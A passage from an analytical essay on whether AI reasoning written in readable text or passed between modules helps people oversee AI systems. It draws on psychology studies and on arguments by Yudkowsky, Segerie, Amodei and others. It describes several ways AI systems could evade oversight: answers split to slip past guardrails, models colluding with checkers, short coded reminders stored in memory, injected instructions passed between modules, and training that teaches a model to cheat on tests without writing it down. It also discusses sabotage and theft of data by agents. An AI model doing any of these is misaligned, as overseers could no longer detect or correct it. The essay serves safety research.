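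A monitor could address this by reading all the messages together. That should work well when the coordinator has written down the purpose, but less well when the purpose exists only in the coordinator's activations or is known only to the user. The monitor would also have to read far more text, and might have to split the reading among modules.

*Scientist AI* has a version of the same problem. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* acknowledges that a user could repeatedly ask what an agent would do to achieve some goal, carry out each answer and report back on what happened. Even if every answer were an honest prediction, the loop as a whole would act like an agent. As a defence, the paper proposes using a copy of *Scientist AI* as a guardrail that estimates the risk of harm and blocks an answer when the risk is too high.

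In the version by Bengio and colleagues, the guardrail compares the log-odds of harm if the system gives an answer with the log-odds if it withholds it. The log-odds are the logarithm of the odds, which are the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. With a threshold of 1 for the increase, ten answers that each raise the log-odds by 0.7 would all pass individually. If the increases add up, they raise the log-odds by 7, which takes a 1% chance of harm to about 92%.

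A guardrail could avoid this by predicting how the user will combine the answers, but that is much harder than judging them one at a time. Bengio and colleagues set a separate limit on harm from the deployment as a whole, but their result concerns a Predictor that becomes dangerous by itself and excludes people who misuse an honest one. They also leave open whether the guarantee holds when several Predictors interact.

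An open agency can go wrong even when its user is honest. Suppose one plan in a thousand has a flaw that the critics can't see and that makes the plan look better than all the others. If the planners write 5,000 plans and the critics choose the best, the chance that at least one plan has the flaw is 1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰⁰, or more than 99%. In that case the critics will choose a flawed plan, even though no module has a harmful goal. Drexler would use diverse, independent critics, which helps if they have different blind spots. He would also have the agents act in small steps, so that monitors have a chance to notice a problem before the plan is complete.

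### What gets lost in the split

Suppose the patients on the drug in the clinical trial also ate a low-salt diet, and the methods section mentions this. The methods module was asked what the control group took, so it left out the diet. The results module was not given that section. All the answers the final module receives are correct, but it attributes to the drug an improvement that may have come from eating less salt.

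The designer could let the final module ask follow-up questions, allow longer answers or give each module more of the report. These changes all help, but they take time and money. They also weaken the original design, because a module that receives the whole report is in the same position as a single model. Even if the final module can ask follow-up questions, it may not ask about the diet, since nothing in the answers suggests that the groups ate differently.

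Other tasks are hard to put into written steps. Conjecture's examples are imitating a style and automations that have to be quick, which it doesn't want to put through "the equivalent of 17 post-its". Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini expect language agents to struggle with tasks that take know-how or experimentation. They suggest adding modules trained by reinforcement learning for narrow tasks of this kind. This would improve performance, but the system would again contain parts that people can't read.

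### Powerful modules and independent checks

Restricting modules to text messages doesn't limit what happens inside them. Drexler says that his design assigns roles, and that an arbitrarily capable model could fill any of them. A planner that can design a factory can probably also hide something in the design, and the overseers will see only the finished plan. Some critics therefore think that dividing AI into services can't avoid the hard part of making AI safe. They argue that either the modules are too weak to do the important work, or one of them is so powerful that making it safe is just as hard. In an open agency, the powerful module would most likely be the planner.

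Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini discuss a similar case, in which a future model they call GPT-10 secretly uses a plan for a Valentine's Day party to advance its own goals. They think this would be very difficult. Nobody tells the model that its output controls an agent, so it has no reason to mislead. Its weights also don't change while the agent runs, so it would have to store any long-term scheme in the memory file, where people could read it.

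The first part of this reply is weaker than it used to be, because developers now train models specifically to act as agents, and a model can often work out from a prompt that it is planning for one. Bengio and colleagues also cite evidence that models can detect when someone is evaluating them and change their behaviour. The point about memory is stronger, since a detailed scheme written in plain English would be easy to find. But a model might need only a short reminder, such as an odd choice of words, that means nothing to a human reader.

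One answer is to use smaller or weaker modules. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini suggest keeping the language model at about the level of GPT-4 and improving the agent's memory, speed and tools. Conjecture also wants to avoid using the most powerful models available. A weaker module can do less in its activations, so more of the work on a hard task has to appear in the messages. It also makes more mistakes, and some tasks may be beyond it however finely the designer divides them. Conjecture intends its systems to be less powerful than superintelligence. *Cognitive Emulation* also concedes that this is a slower path to AGI, which could discourage companies that are racing to get there first.

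If plans were checked independently, the system could use stronger modules. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini propose that a model such as GPT-4 grade each plan for effectiveness and danger, and that the system stop the agent whenever a plan fails. This works only if the checker can see what is wrong with a plan from a more capable model. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* proposes a guardrail called Scientist AI, which would avoid that mismatch because it is required to be at least as capable as the AI it guards. But then the overseers have to trust a second powerful model, whose internal reasoning they can't read either.

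Supporters of open agencies argue that powerful models would find it hard to collude if developers set them up properly. Checkers should be less likely to collude if developers train them separately, reward them for finding faults and keep them from remembering earlier tasks. But if two modules are copies of the same model, they may share a blind spot or recognise each other's hints, even without a private channel.

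Text can also carry an attack from one module to the next. If the trial report contained a hidden instruction to call the drug safe, the results module might copy it into its answer, and the final module might follow it. A commenter on the forum version of Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's paper raised the security of the underlying model as an objection. The commenter noted that the AI researcher Paul Christiano had worried about such attacks in an earlier scheme somewhat similar to language agents, and that his proposed solutions had significant drawbacks. Bengio and colleagues exclude such attacks from their safety argument.

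The work of checking a system grows quickly with its size. Suppose a system splits a question into three, then splits each of those into three, and so on for four rounds in all. With one module per question, that makes 1 + 3 + 9 + 27 + 81 = 121 modules. If each module is right 99% of the time, errors are independent, and any error spoils the result, the system is right only about 30% of the time.

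If every module has a checker that finds 90% of the errors and gets them corrected, the success rate rises to about 89%, but the system needs at least 242 model runs to answer one question. If the checkers tend to make the same mistakes as the modules and find only half of the errors, the success rate is about 55% with the same number of runs. Using a different model for the checks might raise the rate again, but the developer would have to train or buy that model and test whether its mistakes are different.

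## The objection that words report thinking and do not contain it

Overseers learn about an AI system's reasoning from an account in words, as people usually learn about each other's, whether the system consists of one model or many. Critics doubt that this works well even among people. If a person's words only report thinking that happens elsewhere, and can report it wrongly, the same may be true of a machine's words.

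### Reasons people give afterwards

In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) describe asking 52 passers-by in a shop which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. People chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. Nobody mentioned position when explaining a choice, and virtually everyone denied that it had mattered when asked about it directly. The qualities they cited instead could not explain why they preferred one pair, because all four pairs shared them.

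In another experiment, 81 students memorised pairs of words, some of which hinted at answers to later questions. Students who had learned "ocean-moon", for example, were more likely to answer "Tide" when asked to name a detergent. Across eight such hints, the share of students giving the expected answer rose from 10% to 20%. Nearly all the students remembered the word pairs, but almost none gave them as a reason for their answers. They said that Tide was the best-known detergent, that their mother used it, or that they liked the box.

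Nisbett and Wilson conclude that people who explain their choices often pick a cause that seems plausible instead of looking inward. In one supporting experiment, they gave students a passage from a John Updike novel, with or without a description of a baby's messy crib. The description made no detectable difference to how moved the students were, but 86% of those who had read it said it had made the story more powerful. Students who had not read it predicted almost exactly the same effect. On this theory, people will explain themselves correctly when the real cause is also one that seems plausible.

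These experiments can show that a factor influenced a group, but not what moved any one person. If 10% of students would have given the expected answer without a hint, about half of those who gave it after a hint would have done so anyway, and "my mother uses Tide" may have been the true reason for some of them. Nisbett and Wilson also concede that some shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking silly. They asked their questions seconds or minutes after the choice, and accept that people might do better if someone interrupted them during it. Critics later complained that Nisbett and Wilson had never defined which mental processes people supposedly can't report. A reanalysis of a related experiment found that its participants had some access to their mental processes.

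Studies of split-brain patients show that a person can sincerely explain a choice without knowing its cause. To treat severe epilepsy, surgeons had cut the main bundle of nerve fibres between the two halves of these patients' brains. In the best-known case, the neuroscientists Michael Gazzaniga and Joseph LeDoux showed a chicken claw to the left half of a patient's brain, which controlled his speech, and a snowy scene to the right half. He then chose related pictures, a chicken with his right hand and a shovel with his left. When asked about the shovel, he said it was for cleaning out the chicken shed.

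The experimenters knew what each half of the brain had seen, so they could tell that this explanation was invented. But such patients are rare and have unusual brains, so the studies can't show how often healthy people invent explanations in this way. The closest parallel in AI is a modular system in which one module has to explain another module's choice. If the first module received no message giving the reason, its explanation can only be a guess, though it may be a very fluent one.

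### Thinking aloud

People can also think aloud while working on a problem. *Verbal Reports as Data* (Ericsson and Simon, 1980) argues that this is more reliable than explaining afterwards, because people who think aloud put into words what they are attending to at that moment. People who explain themselves later have to remember what they were thinking, and if they never attended to what they are asked about, they have to infer it.

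Suppose someone multiplies 17 by 45 in their head. They may hold 7, 45, a carried 3, the partial product 315 and finally 765 in short-term memory at various points, and they can say each of these aloud. But they can't say how they know that 3 plus 4 is 7, because they retrieve the answer in one step. As practice makes a skill automatic, its intermediate steps stop passing through short-term memory, and the person can no longer report them.

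Later comparisons mostly support Ericsson and Simon. In *A comparison of concurrent and retrospective verbal protocol analysis* (2000), people who talked while making a decision said more, and revealed more of the steps in between, than people who described the decision afterwards. Other researchers tried both methods on four tasks and found substantial forgetting or invention in the later accounts for all four. However, talking aloud also changed how accurately people did simple addition and how well they chose between gambles. Ericsson and Simon had predicted that it might slow people down slightly but would not change the course of their thinking.

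Thinking aloud also can't reveal an influence that the speaker never notices. If the shoppers had talked while comparing the stockings, they might have described the feel of the fabric without mentioning position. The researchers discovered that influence only by counting how often people chose each position.

A reasoning model writes its chain of thought before its answer, so the chain is more like thinking aloud than like a shopper's explanation of a choice already made. The stocking study is therefore a strong reason to distrust a chatbot's explanation of an answer it has already given, but a weaker reason to distrust a chain of thought, where it applies mainly to influences that take no reasoning.

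### Whether people think in language

Someone who thinks aloud may be translating thoughts that were not in words. In *Language is primarily a tool for communication rather than thought*, Fedorenko, Piantadosi and Gibson (2024) argue that adults do not need language for any kind of thinking tested so far.

Some of their evidence comes from aphasia, the loss of language after a stroke or other brain damage. Some people with severe aphasia can hardly understand or produce a sentence, yet can do mathematics, reason about causes and work out what another person believes. The New York Times (2024) gives the example of patients who see 123 next to 321 and recognise that 456 should go with 654. Other evidence comes from brain scans of healthy people, which show that a network of areas, mostly in the left half of the brain, responds to language whether people hear it, read it or see it signed. The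 same areas show little activity while people do arithmetic, solve logic problems or read computer code.

Conversely, some people have a good command of words and grammar but reason poorly, so fluent language is not evidence of sound thinking. Fedorenko and colleagues add that languages look well suited to communication. For example, common words tend to be short, and ambiguity lets speakers leave out what listeners already know.

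In *Evidence from formal logical reasoning*, Kean, Fung and colleagues (2026) tested whether people need language for formal logic, where one might most expect them to need it. They gave people in a brain scanner pairs of number lists, such as 5, 7 followed by 7, 5, 7, and asked them to work out the rule. The brain's language areas responded little or no more when people had to find a rule than when they only had to apply one. The result was similar when comparing hard logical arguments with easy ones. Two patients with severe aphasia, who scored no better than chance on sentence comprehension, could still find the rules and complete visual patterns.

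The scans alone don't rule out reasoning in words, because they compare a harder task with an easier one. If people silently talked themselves through both, the language activity would cancel out. The patients make this explanation less likely, but there were only two of them, and both had used language for years before their injuries. Kean and colleagues say their work doesn't show whether children need language to learn to reason.

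The main reply is that language can shape thinking even if the brain handles the two in different places. *How Important Is Language for Human-Like Intelligence?* (Lupyan et al., 2026) cites studies in which people with aphasia did worse on supposedly non-verbal reasoning, or had trouble seeing that cherries and bricks are alike in colour. Deaf children who grow up without a sign language struggle with some spatial tasks and with understanding other minds. Healthy adults also find it harder to learn rules while doing a separate verbal task. People who have no number words struggle to keep track of exact quantities, even in a society that uses numbers.

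Fedorenko and colleagues respond that brain damage often affects reasoning as well as language because the areas responsible for each lie close together, and that children without language miss a major source of information about the world. In *Language Is a “Quite Useless” Tool*, Watumull rejects their view more completely, arguing that language creates thoughts and that people use it primarily to communicate with themselves.

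Lupyan et al. argue that words supply ready-made abstractions that help people think in whatever medium the brain uses, not that people think in sentences. This view is compatible with most of the evidence from aphasia, so the two sides disagree more about how people acquire their abilities than about what adults can do without words. The human brain does at least some difficult reasoning in a medium other than language, so reasoning well doesn't by itself require an AI system to reason in text that people can read.

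### Yudkowsky's argument about words

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, draws a conclusion about machines from a similar view of human language. Yudkowsky (2022), in *AGI Ruin*, a list of reasons to expect advanced AI to kill everyone, writes that "Words only trace our real thoughts." His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. What people say and write exposes only part of the surface of their thinking.
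2. The rest is not in any dataset, so a model can't learn it by direct imitation.
3. A system that imitates only the exposed part will lack much of what makes people capable.
4. A system could make up for this if it contained an intelligence of its own that worked out what the people behind the words were thinking. But then it would no longer really be imitating human thought.

He concludes that it is hard, and probably impossible, to train a powerful system entirely on human words or other content people can read, unless the system contains such an intelligence.

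Language models have since become very capable after learning mostly from text, but this doesn't refute him, because he allows for it in the fourth step. Lupyan et al. describe much the same process more favorably. To predict the next word well, a model has to learn a lot about the world that produced the words. They think it learns many of the concepts and causal relations that people use.

The disagreement is then about how closely a model's internal reasoning resembles human thought. One commenter on *AGI Ruin* guessed that a brain predicting what it will sense is deeply analogous to a model predicting text, and that both are capable for fundamentally the same reason. Yudkowsky's argument about words can't rule this out, because it shows only that a model could write like a person without thinking like one.

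The argument is most damaging to designs such as Conjecture's, which are meant to solve problems the way people do. If an expert can't put the crucial step into words, the designers can't write it into the procedure. They have to either accept worse results or use a language model for that step, in which case nobody knows how the step works.

An overseer can monitor a model without being able to follow all of its thinking. Suppose a model can spot weaknesses in a computer network in a way that no person could follow. It might still have to write down which machines it will break into and in what order, and an overseer could stop it based on that list.

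### Notes to oneself and messages to an audience

People write differently for themselves and for others. Ericsson and Simon cite research from the 1960s in which people described things they had seen. Descriptions for their own later use were compact and full of private references, but people describing things for someone else did extra work to find terms that person would understand.

A message has to be understood and well received, so it is easier to read than a note that only has to be useful to its writer, but it also gives the writer a reason to shade the truth. Suppose a warehouse manager writes "blue ones again, ring D" on a pad, and then writes to the supplier that "a small number of units in the latest delivery showed minor defects". An outsider can't follow the note, but the manager had no reason to make it misleading. The letter is clear, but the manager chose "small" and "minor"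 to keep the supplier friendly.

A chain of thought is close to a note that a model writes for itself if the developer rewards only the result. In a modular system, most of the text is messages between modules. This does little harm if a module only passes on a figure from a table and gains nothing from the answer. But in Drexler's open agency, planners submit plans to critics, which choose between them. If the developer trains the planners to get their plans chosen, they may learn to leave out weaknesses that the critics would penalize. The developer could instead reward planners for how their plans turn out, but a plan for a factory could take years to show results. The developer could also have each planner keep working notes that the critics never see and that don't affect its reward, and let a separate monitor read them.

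An audience may shape private human reasoning too. The cognitive scientists Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber argue that people evolved the ability to reason mainly to persuade others and to judge their arguments. This would explain why people easily think of reasons for what they already believe, and why they are stricter with other people's arguments than with their own. A commenter on *AGI Ruin* goes further and suggests that much apparent irrationality is really deception that extends into people's inner monologue.

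It's hard to test a theory about why an ability evolved, and people also reason alone about problems where there is nobody to persuade. But the theory suggests how a model's notes could mislead even if its developer never rewards them. Most pretraining text was written for readers, and much of it defends a conclusion the writer had already reached, so a model may have learned to do the same. The theory also offers some support for using separate critics, since it implies that people are better at finding faults in other people's arguments than in their own.

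### What an incomplete record is worth

Defenders of monitoring can accept most of this and still want to read the text. Ericsson and Simon treated what people say about their thinking as data for a theory to explain, like eye movements, without assuming it was accurate. They also thought some statements were better evidence than others. If an experimenter asks whether someone used an intermediate goal and the person says yes, the answer may be a guess. If the person mentions that goal while working, and it fits the other evidence, the remark is much harder to explain unless they were using the goal. Similarly, a model that writes "first I need to turn off the log" while working gives better evidence of its intentions than one that answers a question about whether it is behaving well.

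Suppose that a model attempts sabotage in 1,000 of 100,000 runs, and that its chain of thought reveals the sabotage in only 400 of them. A monitor flags those 400, along with one in 1,000 of the innocent runs, or 99 in all. About 80% of the 499 flagged runs are then real sabotage, so an alarm is worth acting on. Of the runs it doesn't flag, 0.6% are sabotage, compared with 1% of all runs before monitoring. Reading the text catches 400 attempts, but does little to show that any particular unflagged run is safe.

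### A writer who has to reread

People differ from transformers in one important respect, because they can go on thinking when they stop talking. The patients with aphasia worked out rules with almost no usable language. A transformer can continue a long series of dependent steps only by writing.

The model's text is therefore more like arithmetic done on paper than like speech. Someone who multiplies 17 by 45 on paper might write down 315 and 450 and add them to get 765. If somebody else secretly changes the 315 to 375, the answer becomes 825. The written number is part of the calculation, so it would be odd to call it a report of thinking that happened elsewhere. When a model depends on an earlier line of its own text in this way, the objection fails for that line.

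But a model can reread everything it has written and still leave out what decided the answer. The shoppers' preference for the right-hand stockings probably took no chain of reasoning, and a model could have an equally quick preference for one applicant's name. It wouldn't need to write this preference down, because the name stays in its input and can affect every forward pass. The stocking study is a good guide to influences like these, but a poor one to long calculations, where the model has to store partial results somewhere. A researcher could test for such a preference by varying the name, much as Nisbett and Wilson compared students who had seen a hint with students who had not.

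## The objection that readable reasoning would not make a system safe

Suppose the objection about words and thinking fails completely, and a model writes down every factor that determines what it does, in English that any competent reader can follow. Some people would be glad to have such a model but still don't think it would be safe.

One of them is Charbel-Raphaël Segerie (2023), in *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability*. Most of his essay attacks post hoc interpretability, and he recommends readable reasoning instead. He thinks it is far easier to monitor a chain of thought than to probe a network's internals, and he also likes the idea of modules that send each other messages in plain English. He assigns a probability of about 60% to a set of hypotheses under which advanced models would do much of their reasoning in text, while Fabien Roger, who proposed the hypotheses,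 assigned them 20%.

But Segerie also argues that people would still be in danger if they understood AI systems completely. Physicists understand how atomic bombs work, but the bombs are just as dangerous. Reading the mind of Voldemort, the murderous wizard in Harry Potter, wouldn't make anyone safe either, because somebody would still have to lock him up. Segerie adds that nobody has claimed otherwise, so the dispute is about how much safety readable reasoning would bring.

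### From a sentence to a prevented harm

Reading a model's text prevents harm only if several things happen in sequence. Suppose a company gives an AI agent access to its customer records, and the agent sometimes tries to copy them to an outside server.

| Step | Probability, given the step before | Attempts remaining out of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| The plan appears in the text | 0.95 | 950 |
| The monitor notices it | 0.90 | 855 |
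| Someone acts in time | 0.80 | 684 |
| The action works | 0.90 | 616 |

The company prevents 0.95 × 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.9 ≈ 62% of the thefts, even though each step succeeds at least 80% of the time. In this example, the company would gain more from a faster response than from a more faithful model. It would prevent 77% of the thefts if someone always acted in time, but only about 65% if the plan always appeared in the text.

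Because the other 38% get through, the chance of at least one failure grows with each attempt. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of five gets through is 1 − 0.616⁵, or about 91%. Even a safeguard that stops 99.9% of attempts has a 63% chance of failing at least once in 1,000 attempts. The company can survive a few thefts, so stopping most of them helps it a great deal. But if a single failure would be irreversible, stopping most attempts may only delay that failure.

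This calculation assumes that the company learns nothing from the attempts it catches. If it shuts the agent down for good the first time it catches one, the agent can succeed only if its first attempt gets through, so the chance of any theft stays at 38%. But if the company then installs a new version with the same fault, it takes the same risk again. After five versions in total, the chance of at least one theft is back to 91%.

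Proponents usually reply that monitoring should be one layer of protection among several. If a separate program watches outgoing traffic and stops half of the thefts that the monitoring lets through, 19% of attempts succeed instead of 38%. The second layer helps less if it tends to miss the same attempts as the first.

Some interpretability researchers now have similarly modest hopes for their own tools. Introducing a podcast interview with Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, a founder of the field, Robert Wiblin reports that Nanda thinks the field's most ambitious vision is "probably dead". Nanda sees no path to understanding deeply and reliably what AI systems are thinking. A tool that can't do that may still be a useful layer of protection. For example, a low-compute test of a model's activations could pick out suspicious cases for a slower monitor that reads the chain of thought.

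Forecasts about research can be wrong. In a comment on Segerie's essay, the researcher Richard Ngo objected that big breakthroughs open up possibilities that are very hard to imagine beforehand. This is a good reason to keep funding interpretability research, but it doesn't justify relying on interpretability before a breakthrough comes.

An argument that lowers one of the four probabilities shows that readable reasoning is insufficient. To show that it is useless, an argument would have to bring one of them close to zero or show that preventing these harms makes no difference in the end.

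### Finding a fault and fixing it

If the monitor works and the company reads the agent's plan to steal the records, it learns that the agent is bad, but it still doesn't know how to build a good one. Yudkowsky, of MIRI, makes this argument in *AGI Ruin* about a network's internal numbers, and it applies equally to text. He writes that knowing a medium-strength system is planning to kill people doesn't let anyone build a high-strength system that isn't planning to kill people.

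Yudkowsky expects that people could build a safe system if they had a hundred years and could try again after every failure. He compares today's methods to the sigmoid, a complicated and fragile function that designers used in most neural networks for decades. They later adopted a much simpler function that replaces negative numbers with zero. A simple solution for safety may exist too, but people have to find it before their first failure with a system powerful enough to kill everyone.

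Since his complaint is about time and retries, developers can answer part of it by learning more from each safe experiment. Suppose a coding model passes all its tests, but its chain of thought shows that it deletes the ones it can't pass. Without the chain of thought, the developer might have taken months to discover this. With it, they can fix the training tasks and start again the same week. Pachocki argues that checking alignment methods, the techniques for getting a model to try to do the right thing, is currently arguably more important than the methods themselves. OpenAI has bet mainly on reading the chain of thought to do this checking.

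Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has a similar hope for post hoc tools. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), he compares them to an MRI scanner. A doctor scans a patient, prescribes a drug and scans again to see whether it is working. He would bet strongly that within five to ten years such a scan will be able to diagnose problems reliably in even very advanced AI. Anthropic's nearer goal was to be able to detect most problems in a model by 2027.

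In one exercise, an Anthropic team deliberately put a fault into a model, and other teams had to work out what was wrong with it. Several succeeded, some with the help of interpretability tools. But finding a planted fault is easier than establishing that an ordinary model has none. The comparison with medicine also holds only if there is a drug to prescribe, which Yudkowsky doubts.

A developer who cannot fix an unsafe system can still stop work on it. Amodei, writing before the security incidents of 2026, points out that it is hard to rally support against a danger while nobody can catch models "red-handed" thinking deceitful thoughts. Readable text is especially useful as evidence because a company director or a regulator can understand a written plan to steal records without knowing anything about neural networks.

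However, a model may have no bad plan to reveal while its developer is testing it. Segerie quotes the researcher Evan Hubinger, who compares such a model to a factory cleaning robot that has no plan for what to do in a jungle. A model that has never had a chance to seize power may not be planning to, but it might still seize power if the chance arose. Yudkowsky similarly expects that an AI will seriously consider overpowering its creators only once it expects to succeed.

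Developers would therefore have to keep reading a model's reasoning after releasing the model, and be able to stop it the first time such a plan appears. If they can do that, or can trace a fault back to its cause, Yudkowsky's argument shows only that reading is insufficient. Reading would be useless if developers could neither fix a dangerous model nor bring themselves to stop using it.

### Plans that readers can't judge

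A reader can follow every sentence of a plan without knowing what the plan will do. Yudkowsky imagines showing an air conditioner's design to people in the thirteenth century. They could study every part and still not understand why the air comes out cold, because the machine relies on laws of physics they don't know. He argues that a powerful AI will consider options that people don't, and that its actions will have effects in a world nobody fully understands. In his view, any plan that people could check completely would be too weak to protect the world from other dangerous AI systems.

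Segerie gives a simpler case, in which a system plans to consult a recipe book and follow its instructions. This description of the plan is complete and accurate, but anyone who wants to know what will happen also has to read the book.

Suppose that an AI system recommends new settings for 400 safety switches in a power grid. An engineer can easily understand that switch 212 should disconnect at a slightly higher frequency than before. But the 400 switches form 79,800 pairs, and two settings that are sensible individually may cause a blackout together. The engineer could approve every line and still miss such a pair.

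If the text is faithful, though, it should at least reveal a deliberate attack. A system that chose the settings to cause a blackout would have to write down that reason, and the engineer could understand it without understanding the settings. The objection is stronger when the blackout is a side effect. If the system didn't foresee the blackout, or foresaw it and ignored it, the blackout played no part in its choice, so even a faithful chain of thought need not mention it.

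Yudkowsky doesn't expect anyone to get such convenient text, because he thinks an AI's concepts will probably be too alien to translate well into human thinking.

People can also check some answers that they couldn't have found. Few people can see which two numbers multiply to 8,051, but anyone can confirm that 83 and 97 do. The engineer could similarly test the new settings in a simulation, or try them in one district first. This works less well for a plan to reform an economy or win a war, because the simulation might be wrong and a small trial might not show what would happen on a large scale.

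Another AI system could judge the plan, but Yudkowsky expects sufficiently intelligent systems to cooperate against people. He argues that if each can reason about the other's program, the system that wrote the plan could commit to sharing the gains with any checker that approves it, even without sending a message. The two systems couldn't keep this secret if their written reasoning were fully faithful, because the checker would have to write down why it approved the plan.

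The strength of the argument depends on how far the system is ahead of its readers. If it is only somewhat ahead, they will miss some bad plans and catch others. If it is as far ahead of them as a modern engineer is of a thirteenth-century builder, reading its reasoning will be nearly useless for judging what its plans will do, though it could still help them learn what the system is trying to achieve.

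### Punishing what the text reveals

A developer who reads a bad thought will be tempted to train the model not to have it. Yudkowsky argues that training against a detector of bad thoughts produces partly better thoughts and partly bad thoughts that are harder to detect. His argument also undermines the assumption of a perfectly readable model, because training a model against the bad thoughts it writes down may make it less readable.

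Take the coding model again, and suppose that it makes 1,000 attempts at a hard problem. In 900 it works honestly, in 99 it cheats and writes about it, and in one it cheats without writing about it. Honest attempts succeed half the time and so earn 0.5 points on average, while cheating always earns 1. The developer now subtracts a point whenever the chain of thought mentions cheating. The average score is

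(900 × 0.5 + 99 × 0 + 1 × 1) ÷ 1,000 = 0.451

As a rough rule, reinforcement learning makes a behaviour more common if it scores above the average and less common if it scores below. Open cheating now scores 0, so it dies out. Honest work scores 0.049 above the average, so it becomes more common, as the developer wanted. But silent cheating scores 0.549 above the average, about eleven times as far. Once open cheating has disappeared, the average is close to 0.5, and honest work no longer scores above it. Silent cheating still scores twice as much as honest work, so it will replace honest work if training continues long enough. Before this training began, the model mentioned its cheating in 99 of 100 cases.

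Real training is messier, and a model might never happen to try cheating silently. Researchers have since tested penalties of this kind on real models. Still, the arithmetic suggests that the developer would do better to change the tests so that cheating earns nothing. Both kinds of cheating would then score 0, the average would be 0.45, and only honest work would score above it. The developer would use the text to find the loophole but not to set the reward, so the model would gain nothing by hiding its thoughts.

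OpenAI tries to follow a similar rule. According to Pachocki, the company has tried not to supervise its models' reasoning, and it hid the chain of thought in o1-preview, its first reasoning product, mainly to avoid pressure to make the reasoning look good. The rule is easier to follow when a fault has an obvious cause. But if a model flatters its users because people rated flattering answers more highly, the developer may have no quick way to correct the ratings, and penalising every chain of thought that mentions pleasing the user will look like an easy solution.

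Repairing the tests doesn't remove all the pressure either. Suppose a developer trains 20 versions of a model, of which four are safe, 15 are bad and show it in their text, and one is bad but conceals it. If the developer discards every version with alarming text and picks one of the remaining five, the chance of getting a safe one rises from 20% to 80%, but there is still a 20% chance of getting the bad one, whose text will give no warning.

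Segerie also notes that a system can be deceptive even if none of its parts is dangerous. A useful assistant has to predict what people will believe, keep track of who knows what and leave out unimportant details. Developers can penalise every deception they find during training, but the model still needs these skills and may later combine them into a new deception.

More than the other arguments, this one could show that reading a model's reasoning is useless or even harmful, because a developer whose training has hidden the bad thoughts may trust the model more than before. The argument is strong when developers reward reasoning that looks innocent, but much weaker when they only read it.

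### Harm without a bad intention

AI systems could cause many disasters without wanting to cause harm. Segerie lists several ways in which AI could threaten humanity without deceiving anyone, and thinks that at least half of the risks on a list from the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, don't directly involve deception. One of his examples is "you get what you measure", in which AI systems become very good at improving things that are easy to measure, such as reported crime or company profits, while the things people care about get worse.

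A monitor looking for hostile plans will find none in such cases, but readable text can still help readers catch ordinary mistakes. If a model writes that 15% of 240 is 48, a reader can correct it to 36. But if the model relies on a published table that is wrong, the reader may trust the same table and approve the result.

Other harms arise from interactions between systems. Suppose a shop needs 100 heaters, and the order passes through five companies to reach the factory. Each company has an AI purchasing system that adds 20% in case of delays and explains this clearly. The factory receives an order for 100 × 1.2⁵ ≈ 249 heaters. No system has made a mistake that its own company would notice, and only someone who could read the text of all five would see where the extra 149 came from. Pachocki points out that developers now have to train models to cope with a variety of other AI systems,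 which makes it harder to predict a model's behavior from what it did in training.

Whether readable reasoning helps prevent deliberate misuse depends on who reads it. A company that offers a model to the public can check both users' requests and the model's reasoning for signs of a planned crime. But a criminal who runs a model privately can also read its chain of thought, which may make the plan easier to follow and improve. Pachocki also expects that an agent trained for malicious acts will probably go further than its operator intended. Its chain of thought might reveal this, but only to the criminal running it.

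Amodei thinks post hoc interpretability could also help against misuse. Companies put filters on their models, but users find ways around them, and a company can discover each one only by testing. If developers could look inside a model, they might be able to block all such workarounds systematically and find out what dangerous knowledge the model has. A chain of thought is much less useful for this because it contains only what the model needed for one task, and the model may have dangerous knowledge it has never had reason to write down.

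Readable text is just as useful against a model that does plan harm, but a company that could monitor perfectly for bad intentions would still have to deal with these other dangers separately. Pachocki wants to use powerful AI for some of this work, such as securing important computer systems before other AI systems can break into them.

### Developers who build something else

One developer's readable system doesn't make another developer's unreadable one safer. Yudkowsky predicts that two years after the leading developer becomes able to destroy the world, five others will be able to as well. If the leader finds that its system is dangerous and refuses to run it, he argues, somebody else will run a similar one. Building only weak, safe systems doesn't solve this either. He writes that a sponge is perfectly safe, but building one doesn't stop a competitor from building something dangerous.

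If Yudkowsky is right, readable reasoning could work perfectly for a careful developer and still not prevent extinction, though it could prevent many smaller harms. This holds only if one reckless developer is enough to cause the disaster, careful developers can't use their own AI to defend against it, and their example and evidence don't change what others do. Yudkowsky argues for the second condition by claiming that any AI powerful enough to stop other developers would itself be dangerous. People who expect AI to become powerful more gradually have less reason to accept this claim.

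Amodei is more hopeful about what could be done with a lead of about the same length. He argues that if export controls on computer chips gave the United States and other democracies a lead of one or two years over China, they could use part of it to get interpretability working before they built the most powerful systems. If both sides reached that point at the same time, he thinks any slowdown would be essentially impossible. So he agrees with Yudkowsky that competition could make the knowledge useless, but he thinks governments can secure enough time to use it. The lead would still have to be long enough, and the companies ahead would have to choose to slow down.

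Segerie argues that coordination should come first because enough of it would ensure that people survive, whereas no amount of interpretability would. He is right that people could agree not to build dangerous systems at all, but reaching such an agreement may be as hard as any technical problem. Readable reasoning could make agreement easier by giving governments evidence of the danger and something to inspect.

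Competition can also make developers give up readability. *An Alien Mind Jakub Pachocki Warns Us* (2026), a commentary on Pachocki's essay, describes the danger of a "race to the bottom on monitorability". It reports that Pachocki quickly corrected misunderstandings about leaked design changes to OpenAI's Astra model because those misunderstandings might have led to such a race. If other companies believe a rival gained an advantage by making its model's reasoning harder to read, they have a reason to do the same, even if the belief is wrong.

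Some people who make these systems no longer want to rely on voluntary restraint. Pachocki wrote in September 2026 that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed for much longer. He said OpenAI would hold back scaling on its own if necessary. But he also wants widely mandated safety standards for continued development, which outside auditors, government agencies or international bodies could enforce. *An Alien Mind Jakub Pachocki Warns Us* quotes his colleague Micah Carroll, who welcomes voluntary slowdowns but thinks it is hard to rely on every company to slow down when it should.

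A standard that required only readable reasoning would be easy to meet without preventing much harm. The company with the customer records would meet it even if nobody read the agent's text until the next morning. To be effective, the standard would also have to cover how quickly someone reads the text, who has the authority to stop the agent, and whether stopping it works.

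## Whether the written reasoning carries the computation

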